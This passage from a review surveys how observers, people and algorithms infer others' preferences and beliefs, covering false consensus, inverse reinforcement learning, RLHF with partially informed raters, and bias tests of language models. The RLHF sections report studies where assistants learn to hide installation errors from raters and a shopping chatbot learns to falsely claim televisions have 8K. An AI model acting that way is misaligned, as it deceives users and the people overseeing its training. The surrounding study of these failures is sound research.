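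*A curse of knowledge or a curse of uncertainty?* (Samuel, 2023) raises a different problem, using a similar story about a ball. People who knew only that someone had moved the ball gave more probability to boxes that the story never mentioned than did people who knew where it was. Their own uncertainty about where the ball was may have affected their prediction of where its owner would look. If so, the uninformed group has a bias of its own and isn't a perfect benchmark. A second experiment found the same result, though only some kinds of participant seem to have produced it.

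In all these stories, the experimenter states what the character missed, but an observer of real choices usually has to infer it and can make a much larger mistake.

### The walk to a closed café

Suppose a woman who wants lunch walks past an open café to a second one, finds it closed, and comes back to eat at the first. She didn't know the second café was closed, but an observer did.

To put numbers on this, suppose the extra walk is worth 1 unit to her if she enjoys it, as one person in five does, and −1 if she doesn't. The second café's food is worth either 3 units more to her than the first's or 3 units less, with equal probability. She is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. If she knew the second café was closed, only the walk was at stake, because she would have to eat at the first café anyway. If she thought it was open, the food was at stake too. Bayes' rule gives:

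| Observer | Chance that she prefers the second café's food | Chance that she enjoys the walk |
|---|---|---|
| Has seen nothing | 50% | 20% |
| Assumes she knew it was closed | 50% | 40% |
| Assumes she thought it was open | 96% | 23% |
| Thinks either is equally likely | 76% | 31% |

The observer who assumes she knows what he knows doubles his estimate of the probability that she likes walking and learns nothing about her taste in food. An assistant that made the same assumption might suggest longer routes, when she would rather know the café's opening hours.

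The observer in the last row also learns about her beliefs. He ends up 57% sure that she thought the café was open, because people who think so are more likely to make the walk. Her choice the following day could tell him more. If she stops at the first café, she probably had not known the other one was closed. If she walks to the closed café again, she probably likes the walk.

An IRL algorithm that plans with the true map, including the closed door, makes the first observer's mistake every time because it has no variable for what she believed. The error comes from the algorithm's structure, so it would occur even if human observers never made it.

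### Preferences, beliefs and temptation together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built an algorithm that accounts for a person's beliefs as well as her preferences. From her route through a small town of restaurants, it uses Bayes' rule to jointly infer how much she likes each place, which places she thinks are open, how erratic she is, and whether she gives in to temptation.

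Temptation arises from how she discounts future rewards. A reward d steps away counts for its full value divided by 1 + kd, where k measures her impatience. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 10 and a vegetarian meal is worth 20. The doughnut shop is three steps away, on the road to a vegetarian café five steps away. At the start, the meal counts for 20/6, or 3.3, and the doughnut for 10/4, or 2.5, so she sets off for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut counts for 10 and the meal, still two steps away, for 6.7, so she goes into the shop.

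Evans and colleagues call her naive if she doesn't foresee this. A sophisticated walker does, and takes a detour that avoids the shop. A six-step detour to the café would still be worth 2.9 to her at the start, more than the doughnut. When the naive walker eats doughnuts, an algorithm with no term for temptation infers that she prefers them.

On one of their routes, a man goes the long way to the vegetarian café, past a closed noodle shop. He may be avoiding the doughnuts, or he may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. If the algorithm assumes he thought the shop was open, the route suggests that he loves noodles, but if it assumes he knew it was closed, the route is no evidence either way.

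Evans and colleagues then compared the algorithm with people. They asked 31 participants to explain a naive route and 40 to explain the roundabout one, without telling them what the walker knew. People and the algorithm had the same top three explanations for both routes, and both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. People therefore think of ignorance without prompting, at least when they can see that a shop is closed. Another group of 120 learned that the walker knew everything about the restaurants and had chosen the vegetarian café before. They gave their highest ratings to temptation, or to the wish to avoid it.

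In a third experiment, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the vegetarian café once, by the roundabout route. The algorithm estimated a 59% chance that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the participants said that he did. This suggests that many people don't simply count visits. It doesn't establish that most people would infer a preference for the café, because a sample of 50 from an evenly split population could easily produce 54%.

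All three experiments used human judgment as the benchmark because the walkers, like the people on Jern's cards, were imaginary. Evans and colleagues say that finding a different benchmark is a priority for later work.

### Wrong ideas about how things work

Besides being wrong about single facts, such as whether a shop is open, people can be wrong about how something works, which affects everything they do with it. Someone who comes home to a cold house and wants it at 21 degrees may set the thermostat to 30 because she thinks this will heat the house faster. An observer who assumes that she understands thermostats will infer that she wants the house at 30. Hong's Lunar Lander players, who misjudged gravity, were in a similar position.

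Alanqary and colleagues, whose observers recognised the goal behind a wasted key, assume that the person and the observer have the same model of the world. The person in their model therefore always knows what keys do. In a second experiment, the error is closer to a mistaken belief. A character stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words, and in one animation it aims for "pear" but spells "paer". The 27 observers recognised the intended word as soon as all four letters were in the stack, before the character corrected the order.

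Their model treats the misspelling as a temporary confusion that the character can recover from. Someone who believed the word was spelled that way would leave the blocks as they were. To handle such a person, or the woman with the thermostat, an algorithm would have to consider different theories they might hold, much as Evans's algorithm considers different beliefs about shops. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate rewards from planning errors, and these theories add a third unknown.

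Later behaviour can still help an observer who assumes she acts sensibly on her beliefs. If she turns the thermostat down when the room reaches 21 degrees, she probably never wanted 30, which the observer couldn't have told from the first setting alone.

### Raters who see only the log

People who give feedback on AI systems often lack relevant information, as the woman outside the closed café did. They choose between two pieces of work without knowing everything about either. A chatbot may have searched web pages that the rater never sees, or run hundreds of commands and reported only the result.

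*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF learns from such raters. The paper models a rater who sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and applies the Boltzmann rule to the value she expects. Standard RLHF instead assumes that she saw everything. It therefore makes the café observer's mistake of crediting her with knowledge that only the system has, and it learns how good the system's behaviour looks to her.

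Their example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, using simpler numbers than theirs, that the installation works half the time. A success is worth 4 to the user, a failure with a visible error −1, and a failure with a hidden error −3, because it is harder to repair. Not trying is worth 0. The rater reads only the log. If it contains nothing about the installation, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, so an empty log is worth −0.3 to her on average.

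| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows any error | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Installs and hides any error | 0.5 | 1.85 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.3 |

RLHF will teach this assistant to hide its errors, even though the rater doesn't want to be deceived and each of her answers is sensible given what she saw. If she suspected that more than a third of empty logs came from hidden failures, she would prefer to see the error, and training would no longer reward hiding it.

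Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem. In a second example, the assistant's log shows nothing when an installation succeeds, so the rater suspects that the assistant did nothing. The assistant learns to print long reports that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how hard he worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They call this overjustification, and they call hiding errors deceptive inflation.

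Their main theorem says that one or the other must occur if RLHF goes wrong in this setting. It applies when each situation always looks the same to the rater, and it compares the behaviour that looks best to her with the behaviour that is best, when these differ. The reason is short. For any way of behaving:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

Behaviour that RLHF wrongly prefers has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the best behaviour. The rater must therefore overestimate it more than the best behaviour, underestimate it less, or both. It is called deceptive inflation if the rater overestimates it more and it looks better, and overjustification if the rater underestimates it less and its true value is lower.

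The obvious remedy is to tell the algorithm what the rater saw and what she would have believed. This helps, but Lang and colleagues prove that it can leave some values undetermined even with unlimited feedback. Suppose the algorithm knows about the 10% and has learned that an empty log is worth −0.3 to the rater. Then:

0.1 × (value of a hidden failure) + 0.9 × (value of not trying) = −0.3

The true values, −3 and 0, satisfy this equation, but so do 6 and −1. An assistant that adopted the second pair would hide every error it could. More comparisons can't determine each event's value if the rater never sees anything that distinguishes the two events.

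In four small simulations, standard RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version given the rater's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback was consistent with more than one answer. They also prove that when the feedback determines every value, a slightly wrong model of the rater's beliefs leads to only slightly wrong values. Even a roughly correct model is difficult to get, since raters differ and nobody forms a belief about every line of a long log. Other possible remedies are to show raters everything in a few expensive cases, or to let them question the system about what it did.

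### Ratings given after the consequences

Another approach, proposed by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) in *RLHS*, is to collect feedback when the rater knows more, after a person has acted on a chatbot's advice and seen what happened. Real consequences can be slow, costly or harmful, so a language model simulates them. In their main example, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see the specifications. The shopper decides what to buy, the simulation reveals whether the chosen television has 8K, and the evaluator then judges the chatbot's service.

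They trained one chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given in hindsight. The first learned to say that televisions had 8K when they didn't. Two hundred people then tried the finished chatbots, and rated them before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
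| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The true value is −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. People who used the first chatbot would therefore have done better, on average, to buy nothing. Their ratings before the outcome did not reveal this, since they were about as satisfied as everyone else.

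Hindsight helps because the ratings then depend on a television's specifications, which the chatbot's words can't change. Immediate ratings reward the chatbot for changing what a shopper expects. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead, as long as the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. The benefit extended beyond shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, the original model averaged 0.44, compared with 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings and 0.43 after training on immediate ones.

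People judged only the finished chatbots. During training, a language model played the shopper, simulated the outcome and rated the advice, so the experiment doesn't show how well hindsight ratings from real people would work. Real people who know the outcome may also show the curse of knowledge and blame an adviser for missing something nobody could have known. This would be unfair in a single case but matters less over many. If advice turns out well nine times in ten, and the simulated outcomes match that rate, it will earn good ratings nine times in ten.

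Raters can't use hindsight to correct for problems that the outcome hasn't revealed. A shopper soon discovers that her television lacks 8K, but a hidden installation error may cause no trouble for months, so a rater asked after a week would still give the assistant the top rating.

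## One's own preferences taken as other people's

People may assume that others share their preferences as well as their knowledge. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". The students could refuse and still get their course credit. Each chose privately, then estimated what percentage of the others would agree. Overall, 60% agreed. Those who agreed guessed 62.2% on average, and those who refused guessed 33.0%.

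Lee Ross and his colleagues called this the false consensus effect. People who make a choice give higher estimates of how common it is than people who make the opposite choice. They may still think it is rare. Someone who walks a tightrope between two skyscrapers knows that few people would join him, but he probably finds it less odd than other people do.

Another 320 students read short stories and said what they and their peers would do. In one, a supermarket wants to use a shopper's filmed remarks in an advertisement. In another, a driver gets a speeding ticket that has some details wrong, and can pay $20 or contest it in court. Klein and colleagues repeated both stories in *Many Labs 2* with more than 7,000 people each:

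| Choice | Estimate by people who would do it | Estimate by people who wouldn't | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appear in the advertisement, 1977 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 18.3 |
| Appear in the advertisement, 2018 | 69.2% | 43.4% | 25.8 |
| Pay the fine, 1977 | 71.8% | 51.7% | 20.1 |
| Pay the fine, 2018 | 72.5% | 48.8% | 23.7 |

Three quarters of the findings retested in *Many Labs 2* were weaker than the originals, but these two were stronger. The effect also extends beyond choices. When Ross and colleagues asked students about 34 of their own traits, habits and expectations, the answers went in the predicted direction on 32. Students who preferred brown bread estimated that 52.5% of students preferred it, while those who preferred white bread estimated that 37.4% preferred brown.

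These estimates affect what people infer about one another. Students who had refused to wear the sandwich board drew stronger conclusions about the personality of someone who agreed than about someone who refused (139.7 against 106.8 on a combined scale of eight traits). Students who had agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about both (120.1 and 125.3). This pattern is expected if people treat unusual behaviour as more revealing, as they should. An observer who would donate to a museum, and wrongly assumes every other visitor would too, infers too little from a donation and too much from a refusal.

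### A sample of one

The two groups of students can't both have been right about how many would wear the sign. Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that both may still have reasoned correctly from different evidence, since each student knew his or her own choice. Dawes (1999) complained that even some psychology professors fail to see that a single case is evidence about how common something is, and that they call the inference a false consensus effect when the case is oneself.

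The arithmetic is the same as for drawing chips from an urn. Let p be the share of students who would wear the sign, and suppose that a student initially considers every value of p equally likely. His best estimate is then one half. If he finds that he would agree himself, high values of p become more probable in proportion to p, and his estimate becomes:

∫ p · p dp / ∫ p dp = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3, with both integrals running from 0 to 1

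By the same reasoning, a student who refuses should estimate that one third of students would agree. Unbiased estimates would therefore differ by 33 points, slightly more than the 29-point gap between the estimates of students who agreed to wear the board and those who refused.

If a student knows how n people chose, including himself, and k of them chose a particular option, his estimate of the share of people who would choose it is (k + 1) / (n + 2). If two students who chose differently both learn how the same ten other people chose, their estimates for that option differ by only 1/13, or about 8 points, because each student's own choice is one observation among eleven. With three other people instead of ten, the gap should be 1/6, or about 17 points. The average gap across the four stories of 1977 was also 17 points, so those students gave their own choices about as much weight as someone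 who had already seen three other people choose. This seems reasonable, since students usually know something about their peers.

The estimates for the "Repent" sign are harder to defend. Students who agreed to wear it expected 63.5% of students to agree, and those who refused expected 23.3%, a gap of 40 points. To justify that gap, a student would have to start out believing that students mostly act alike, so that one student's choice is strong evidence of what others would choose. But each group had only 20 students, so chance could have widened the gap.

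Projecting one's own answers onto others can also make estimates more accurate, because most people are in the majority on most questions. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, asked 122 students whether they agreed with 40 personality-test statements, such as "I like poetry", and what percentage of adults would agree. The students' estimates had an average correlation of only 0.07 with the true percentages, and even that almost vanished once the researchers controlled for the students' own answers.

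### When other people's choices are known

Dawes's defence predicts that projection should fade as people learn about others. Krueger and Clement tested this in three ways.

When the students estimated how many people agreed with each of the 40 statements, their errors leaned towards their own answers, with an average correlation of 0.16. An unbiased observer would overestimate agreement no more often for statements he agrees with than for others. Warning students about the bias, or showing them the true percentage after each estimate, made no reliable difference. Students with unusual answers projected no less than students with typical ones, although their own answers were a worse guide to other people's.

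The second experiment used the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly". Each of 97 students learned how one other student, supposedly picked at random, had answered, and estimated how many people would agree with the statement. When the two answers differed, every student had the same evidence, one person who agreed and one who disagreed, so their estimates should have matched. Instead, the estimates averaged 58.89% among students who agreed and 47.22% among those who disagreed. A student's own answer moved the estimate by 21 percentage points, and the other student's answer moved it by 10.

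Finally, 222 students read about the sandwich boards and imagined meeting one, then three, then 20 participants, all of whom had agreed. The gap in estimated agreement between students who would have agreed and those who would have refused began at about 20 points. After 20 imaginary participants it was still 14.89, though Krueger and Clement calculated that it should have been about 4.5.

That last figure may be weaker evidence of self-regard than it seems. After hearing of 20 people who had all agreed, the two groups estimated that 67% and 52% of students would agree, when anyone who took the sample seriously should have said more than 90%. They may have doubted that such a sample was random, or even possible. A student who gives those 20 people little weight relies more on his own choice, so the gap between the groups remains. When another 97 students imagined drawing 20 blue chips from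 an urn, they estimated that 84% of the chips were blue, which was also too low but much closer to the correct 95%.

Economists have since tested false consensus using real choices and paying participants for accuracy. In *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given*, Engelmann and Strobel (2000) found that people who were told what others had chosen gave their own choices too little weight, the reverse of false consensus. They then found a way to restore the effect.

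*The False Consensus Effect* (2004) put people in groups of four, and each person decided whether to have the group play a lottery. Each lottery cost every member €2 and paid one of them €10. Participants then estimated how many of the 12 people in three other groups had chosen a lottery, and won €15 for an exact answer. Some were told how many lotteries their own group had chosen. Others saw only their own earnings, from which they could work out that number. For example, a player who started with €10, chose a lottery and ended up with €16 could work out that the group had played two lotteries and that he had won one.

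All four members of a group could therefore have the same information, so a person's own choice should not have affected the estimate. When players were told the number, those who had chosen the lottery gave lower estimates than the rest of their group in seven of nine mixed groups, with one tie. When players had to work it out, those who had chosen the lottery gave higher estimates in all ten mixed groups, often by more than three people out of 12. They also spent less time on the estimate (59 seconds against 77), so most of them probably never noticed that they could learn anything from their earnings.

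Engelmann and Strobel conclude that false consensus comes from failing to process information, not from thinking oneself special. Their result resembles that of the menu study, in which observers predicted better once someone reminded them how many dishes there had been. It doesn't fully explain Krueger and Clement's second experiment, in which the other student's answer was on the screen, but those students weren't paid to be accurate and had less reason to trust what they were told. I think Engelmann and Strobel's experiment better shows what people do with evidence they believe, though Krueger and Clement's is a fair warning that people often don't use the evidence they have about others.

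### How much the other side likes its candidate

So far, the observer has had to guess what other people chose. In value inference, the observer usually knows what they chose and has to infer how much they liked it. In *Conditional Projection*, Orhun and Urminsky (2013) found that observers rely on their own feelings for this judgment too, even when judging people who made the opposite choice.

Before the first presidential debate of 2008, 351 American voters rated Barack Obama and John McCain from 0 to 10 and estimated how each candidate's supporters would rate them both. The more voters liked their own candidate, the more they expected the other side to like theirs. Each extra point for their own candidate went with an estimate 0.16 of a point higher before the debate, and 0.41 higher among the 153 voters who answered again afterwards. Similarly, the higher voters rated the candidate they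 had rejected, the higher they expected the other side to rate the one it had rejected, by about 0.4 of a point for each extra point both before and after the debate. For example, an Obama voter who quite liked McCain expected McCain voters to quite like Obama.

It could be sensible for people to assume that others found a choice about as easy as they did. Some choices are close for nearly everyone, so a person who found a choice easy has some evidence that others did too. Orhun and Urminsky don't take a position on whether this assumption is an error.

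One of their experiments suggests that part of it is. They asked 89 students to choose between two postcards of their campus, and told about half of them that they would have to give reasons. Those students liked the postcard they rejected less than the others did (4.11 out of 7, against 4.80). They also thought that people who had made the opposite choice liked *their* rejected postcard less (3.80 against 4.32), although those people had supposedly taken part in a survey that asked for no reasons. Real flaws that students noticed while looking for reasons could explain the first difference but not the second, because the postcard those other people had rejected was the one the student kept.

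As a result, two observers can watch the same purchase, agree about which product the buyer prefers, and still disagree about how much she would mind losing it.

### The designer as a sample of one

Someone has to choose an IRL algorithm's prior over reward functions. Until the algorithm has enough data on a person, this prior shapes its inferences about them, much as observers' own preferences shaped theirs in the experiments, even though the algorithm has no preferences of its own to project.

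Imagine a designer who loves a tidy desk and gives a household robot a prior of 90% that any user wants hers tidied. Tidying is worth 1 unit to a user who wants it and −1 to a user who doesn't, leaving the desk alone is worth 0, and β is 1. The robot watches a user leave her papers out every evening:

| Evenings she leaves her papers out | Designer's prior of 90% | Even prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% |
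| 1 | 77% | 27% |
| 2 | 55% | 12% |
| 3 | 31% | 5% |

For two evenings the robot estimates that she probably wants a tidy desk, and it might put her papers away. By Dawes's formula, a designer who knows only his own taste can justify a prior of 67% that someone else shares it. To justify a prior of 90%, he would have to meet seven other people, all as tidy as he is.

Observation corrects this kind of projection, but it can't correct a prior about things that behaviour doesn't reveal, such as how much of a watched visitor's donation is due to generosity. A designer who believes he would have donated even if unwatched can build the same assumption about visitors into the algorithm, and observing more watched visitors will not correct it.

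### One score for many raters

A preference model learns from other people, usually many at once, but gives each response a single score, as if all the comparisons came from one person. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the model's input *hidden context*, such as the rater's identity, the instructions she was following or her passing moods.

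They illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises students on applying to American colleges. Some of its answers mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from poor families. Suppose 80% of the raters come from richer families and find this information slightly annoying, so that its value to them is −1 relative to other content, while its value to the other 20% is 10. If all raters pick the answer they prefer, answers that mention the grant lose 80% of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula scores them 1.39 below the alternative. The chatbot learns to leave the information out for everybody. Yet its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so including it would be better on average, and much better for the students who need it.

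The model has attributed the majority's taste to each user. Its training data couldn't show that the minority cared more, because a comparison records which answer a rater preferred but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting scores to numerical ratings would recover the average value instead. This would require raters to report how much they value each answer on a common scale, which is difficult.

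With more than two responses, the result need not follow the majority either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare every pair equally often, the model ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that each would win. Voting theorists have long known the drawbacks of this rule. Suppose that 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

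| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The model scores B highest, although most raters prefer A. If nobody had written C, the model would have chosen A. B may be the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but the developers didn't decide that it should win. The 60% who prefer A can also change the result by lying. If they pretend to like B least, B's average falls to 40% and A wins. A similar reversal occurred in Xing's earlier example because raters overlooked A's advantages, whereas here everyone pays full attention.

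Distributional preference learning gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. The comparisons contain some evidence about the range, because a response that beats some excellent alternatives but loses to some very bad ones is probably worth different amounts to different people. The method also estimates how much of the variation in scores the visible text explains. Developers can treat a low figure as a sign that the scores depend on something missing from the text.

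Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their model on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Ordinary training mixes the two kinds of comparison, so the purpose of each becomes hidden context. Their model detected the conflict without being told about it. They then had it lower the scores of answers for which it predicted a wide range of possible scores. This made it much less likely to prefer answers produced by jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful, often by making helpfulness conflict with harmlessness.

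This kind of caution suits harmful requests better than information about the Pell Grant. That information would also have a wide range of scores, so a cautious model would avoid it even more firmly. The chatbot needs to find out which kind of student it is talking to.

### Learning one user's taste

A personalised preference model gives each user her own scores. It still has to start from other users' pooled comparisons, because a new user has made none. How quickly it should come to rely less on the pooled data depends on how people differ.

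If short answers win 80% of comparisons, a model might treat each new user as if she had already chosen eight short answers and two long ones. If she then picks the long answer five times in a row, the model still predicts a 53% chance (8 out of 15) that she will prefer a short one next time. That is about right if everyone likes some long answers and some short ones. But if 80% of users always want short answers and 20% always want long ones, her first choice shows that she wants long ones, and the model wrongly attributes other people's taste to her for the next four rounds.

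Both populations produce the same 80% in a dataset that doesn't record who made each choice. Recording an anonymous ID for each rater would distinguish them, since nobody in the second population ever switches. Adding the IDs costs almost nothing compared with collecting the labels.

### Language models as judges and stand-ins

Developers often use a language model instead of people to compare answers. The model may then apply its own preferences rather than the users'. Researchers call it self-preference when the model favours answers that it wrote or that resemble what it would have written.

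A model judge's high scores for its own answers don't prove self-preference, because those answers may be better than its rivals', and an unbiased judge would then prefer them too. If a judge picks its own answers 70% of the time and people who don't know who wrote them pick them 60% of the time, only the extra 10 points suggest self-preference. Even those could reflect a general taste, such as a liking for long answers, that the judge would apply to anyone's writing. To distinguish such a taste from self-preference, a researcher could rewrite a rival's answer in the judge's style without changing its content.

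The evidence that judges have their own preferences is stronger than the evidence that they favour their own writing. The judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured flattery more than people did, and the values of the reward models that Christian and colleagues studied depended on the language model each was built on. A chatbot trained on scores from such systems would be fitted to preferences that its users may never have expressed.

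Language models also predict what people think, which is closer to what the Stanford students did. GPT-4o predicted that people's gambles would be almost exactly as rational as its own, but they were far less rational. This looks like false consensus, but GPT-4o may instead have learned from its training text that people are rational. Ross and colleagues could compare students who had made different choices, and the equivalent for language models is to ask several with different preferences what most people prefer.

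Dawes's defence also needs changing for a language model, because the model's answer isn't one person's. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) describes the view that a model condenses the opinions of everyone who contributed to its training text, so it tends to accept statements that many people have endorsed. If that is right, its opinion should count for much more than a sample of one. People are also good at predicting whether others will agree with some statements. Of 22 people asked about the statement "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 agreed with it and 21 expected others to agree. But developers then train chatbots to be agreeable, careful and good at arithmetic, and to that extent a chatbot's opinions are no longer evidence of anyone else's.

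Repeated answers from one language model don't vary as much as answers from a group of people. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that groups of simulated people agreed more than human groups had when discussing the same logic problem. Groups of reasoning models still largely agreed on the classic version of the problem when they couldn't see one another's answers, so persuasion can't have been the main cause. On another version with the same logical structure, near-total agreement was mostly on a wrong answer. Nobody asked these models to estimate other people's views, so this isn't false consensus in Ross's sense. But a developer who replaced 100 raters with 100 copies of one model could make the same mistake as a student who took his own opinion for everyone's, because the copies' answers would look like survey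 results.

The sandwich-board study is a poor test for a language model because it is so famous that it probably appears in the model's training data. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B on another classic experiment, in which people go along with a group that gives an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. The model never gave the group's answer when the prompt described an ordinary task, but it did so 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment, sometimes after stating the correct answer.

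## Tests of language models for attribution errors

A language model's habits of explaining behaviour may affect the result when it compares answers, plays a user in a simulation or forms the base of a preference model. Several research groups have tested these habits since 2024. Liu, Geng and colleagues compared GPT-4o's predictions with the choices of real gamblers, but most tests of attribution have no known correct answers. Instead, they compare a model's answers with people's judgments, or with the same model's answers to a slightly different question. Agreement with people is weak evidence of accuracy if people are wrong too, and a model can be consistent and still be mistaken.

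### Changing the model's role

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, with 1,000 tests for each bias. The item for the fundamental attribution error describes a controversial action in a business setting. One version tells the model that it took the action, and the other tells it that it observed someone else take it. The model then uses a seven-point scale to choose between an explanation based on character and one based on circumstances. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a model scores highest if it blames circumstances for its own action and character for someone else's. GPT-4o scored 0.18, while random choices would average about zero.

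The item measures the actor-observer asymmetry. Jones and Nisbett proposed in 1971 that people explain their own actions by the situation and other people's by lasting traits. Despite its label, the item can't detect the error that Ross described, because a model that always blamed character and ignored circumstances would give the same answer in both roles and score zero.

People show little of this asymmetry. Malle combined 170 tests of it in a 2006 meta-analysis and found an average effect close to zero, which fell to zero once he corrected for possible publication bias. The asymmetry appeared for negative events but reversed for positive ones, meaning that people tended to excuse their failures and take credit for their successes. A controversial action is presumably a negative event, so GPT-4o's 0.18 may reflect excuse-making. Another of Malberg's items supports this interpretation.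 GPT-4o was told that it had succeeded or failed at a task and asked how far its own qualities explained the result, and it scored 0.59 in the self-serving direction.

Malle's result doesn't count against the Castro experiments, because explaining why someone did something is a different task from inferring their traits or attitudes. *Candidate Articles Excluded from Meta-Analysis*, the supplement to his paper, lists 95 articles that he inspected and left out, nine of them because they measured such inferences.

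Consistency between the actor and observer roles is a better benchmark for a language model than for a person. People know things about their own behaviour that an observer doesn't, whereas the model reads nearly the same text in both roles. Even so, a change of answer isn't always a mistake. A model might have some reason to think it is more careful than the average manager, and so that something unusual must have pushed it into a controversial decision. And if one of the two answers is wrong, the comparison doesn't show which.

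Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, ran a similar test on AI agents. They had GPT-5.1 write 200 records of failed tasks in which the cause was deliberately unclear. For example, code might have timed out because of a slow server or a badly chosen setting. In half of the records an agent worked for a human user, and in the other half it carried out another agent's plan. Each model judged every record twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside reviewer, and had to choose between an internal and an external cause. The table shows how often its answers fitted the asymmetry (external as the agent, internal as the reviewer) and how often they showed the reverse:

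| Model | Human user: fitted | Human user: reversed | Other agent: fitted | Other agent: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 1% | 23% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 1% | 23% | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | 17% | 1% | 23% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13% | 2% | 31% | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29% | 4% | 29% | 3% |
| QwQ-32B | 18% | 3% | 25% | 4% |

If a model's answers only varied at random, they would change in both directions about equally often, so the difference between the columns is better evidence of a role effect than the first figure alone. By this measure, every model shows a role effect, though GPT-5.1's is only 4 points with human users. All the records describe failures, for which people also show the asymmetry. Testing the models on successes would help distinguish an actor-observer effect from excuse-making.

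GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in both roles in 94 of the 100 cases with a human user, although it had written those cases itself under instructions to leave the cause open. When the other party was an agent, it did so in only 42. This may reflect a bias against blaming users. A test that measures only whether the model's answers change between roles would give it a good score, because always favouring the user is consistent.

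### Failures with a known cause

Li and colleagues also built two sets of cases in which the cause is known, which is rare in this literature. A program first fetched evidence, and a language model then used it to answer a question about company finances or to write a database query. If the program had failed to fetch something essential, the correct label was an external cause. If the evidence was complete and the answer was wrong, the cause was internal. The remaining cases were correct answers. Other models then read the records and chose a label. Since Li and colleagues publish how many cases of each kind there were, their results can be set beside a rule that always picks the commonest label:

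| Judge | Finance questions | Database queries |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the commonest label | 42% | 65% |
| QwQ-32B | 53% | 34% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50% | 48% |
| GLM-4.6 | 44% | 35% |
| ReTAS, a 4-billion-parameter model trained for the task | 71% | 61% |

The untrained models did only a little better than the simple rule on finance and much worse than it on databases, where most of the answers they judged were correct. Models asked to diagnose a failure may find one that isn't there. A test for correspondence bias would need to measure whether the models' mistakes lean towards blaming the agent or its circumstances, and accuracy doesn't measure this.

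ReTAS was trained to state the explanation its role suggested, argue against it from the evidence, and then reconcile the two. Before this training, the same small model scored 51% on finance and 33% on databases. Training also made it less likely to excuse itself when acting as the agent and blame the agent when acting as the reviewer, from 23% of cases to 5% on finance and from 22% to 10% on databases. These percentages should be read with some care because the prompts in this part of the study asked for a defensive agent and a critical reviewer, so a model that made excuses as the agent was following its instructions.

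The known causes also concern an AI system's failure on a technical task rather than a person's behavior. A model could learn to check whether a document was missing without getting better at judging why a museum visitor donated.

### Talent, effort, luck and names

Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, examined whether models explain the same outcome differently for different people. A typical prompt says that Wei, who is Chinese, won a national mathematics competition, and offers four reasons: effort, ability, an easy task or good luck. For failures the options are low effort, low ability, a hard task or bad luck. About 140,000 prompts covered ten areas of life, and names signalled gender, race, religion and nationality. The score for each is the probability the model gives to the two personal causes minus the probability it gives to the two external ones:

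d = (p_effort + p_ability) − (p_difficulty + p_luck)

If a model gives effort 40%, ability 30%, difficulty 20% and luck 10%, d is 0.4.

The three main models explained events quite differently even when the prompts did not mention anyone's identity. Aya-Expanse-8B, the smallest, mostly attributed both success and failure to difficulty and luck, while Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B relied most on effort. The prompts don't include how hard the competition was or how many people entered, so readers can't tell which model was closer to the truth. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they have no correct explanations to compare with the models' answers.

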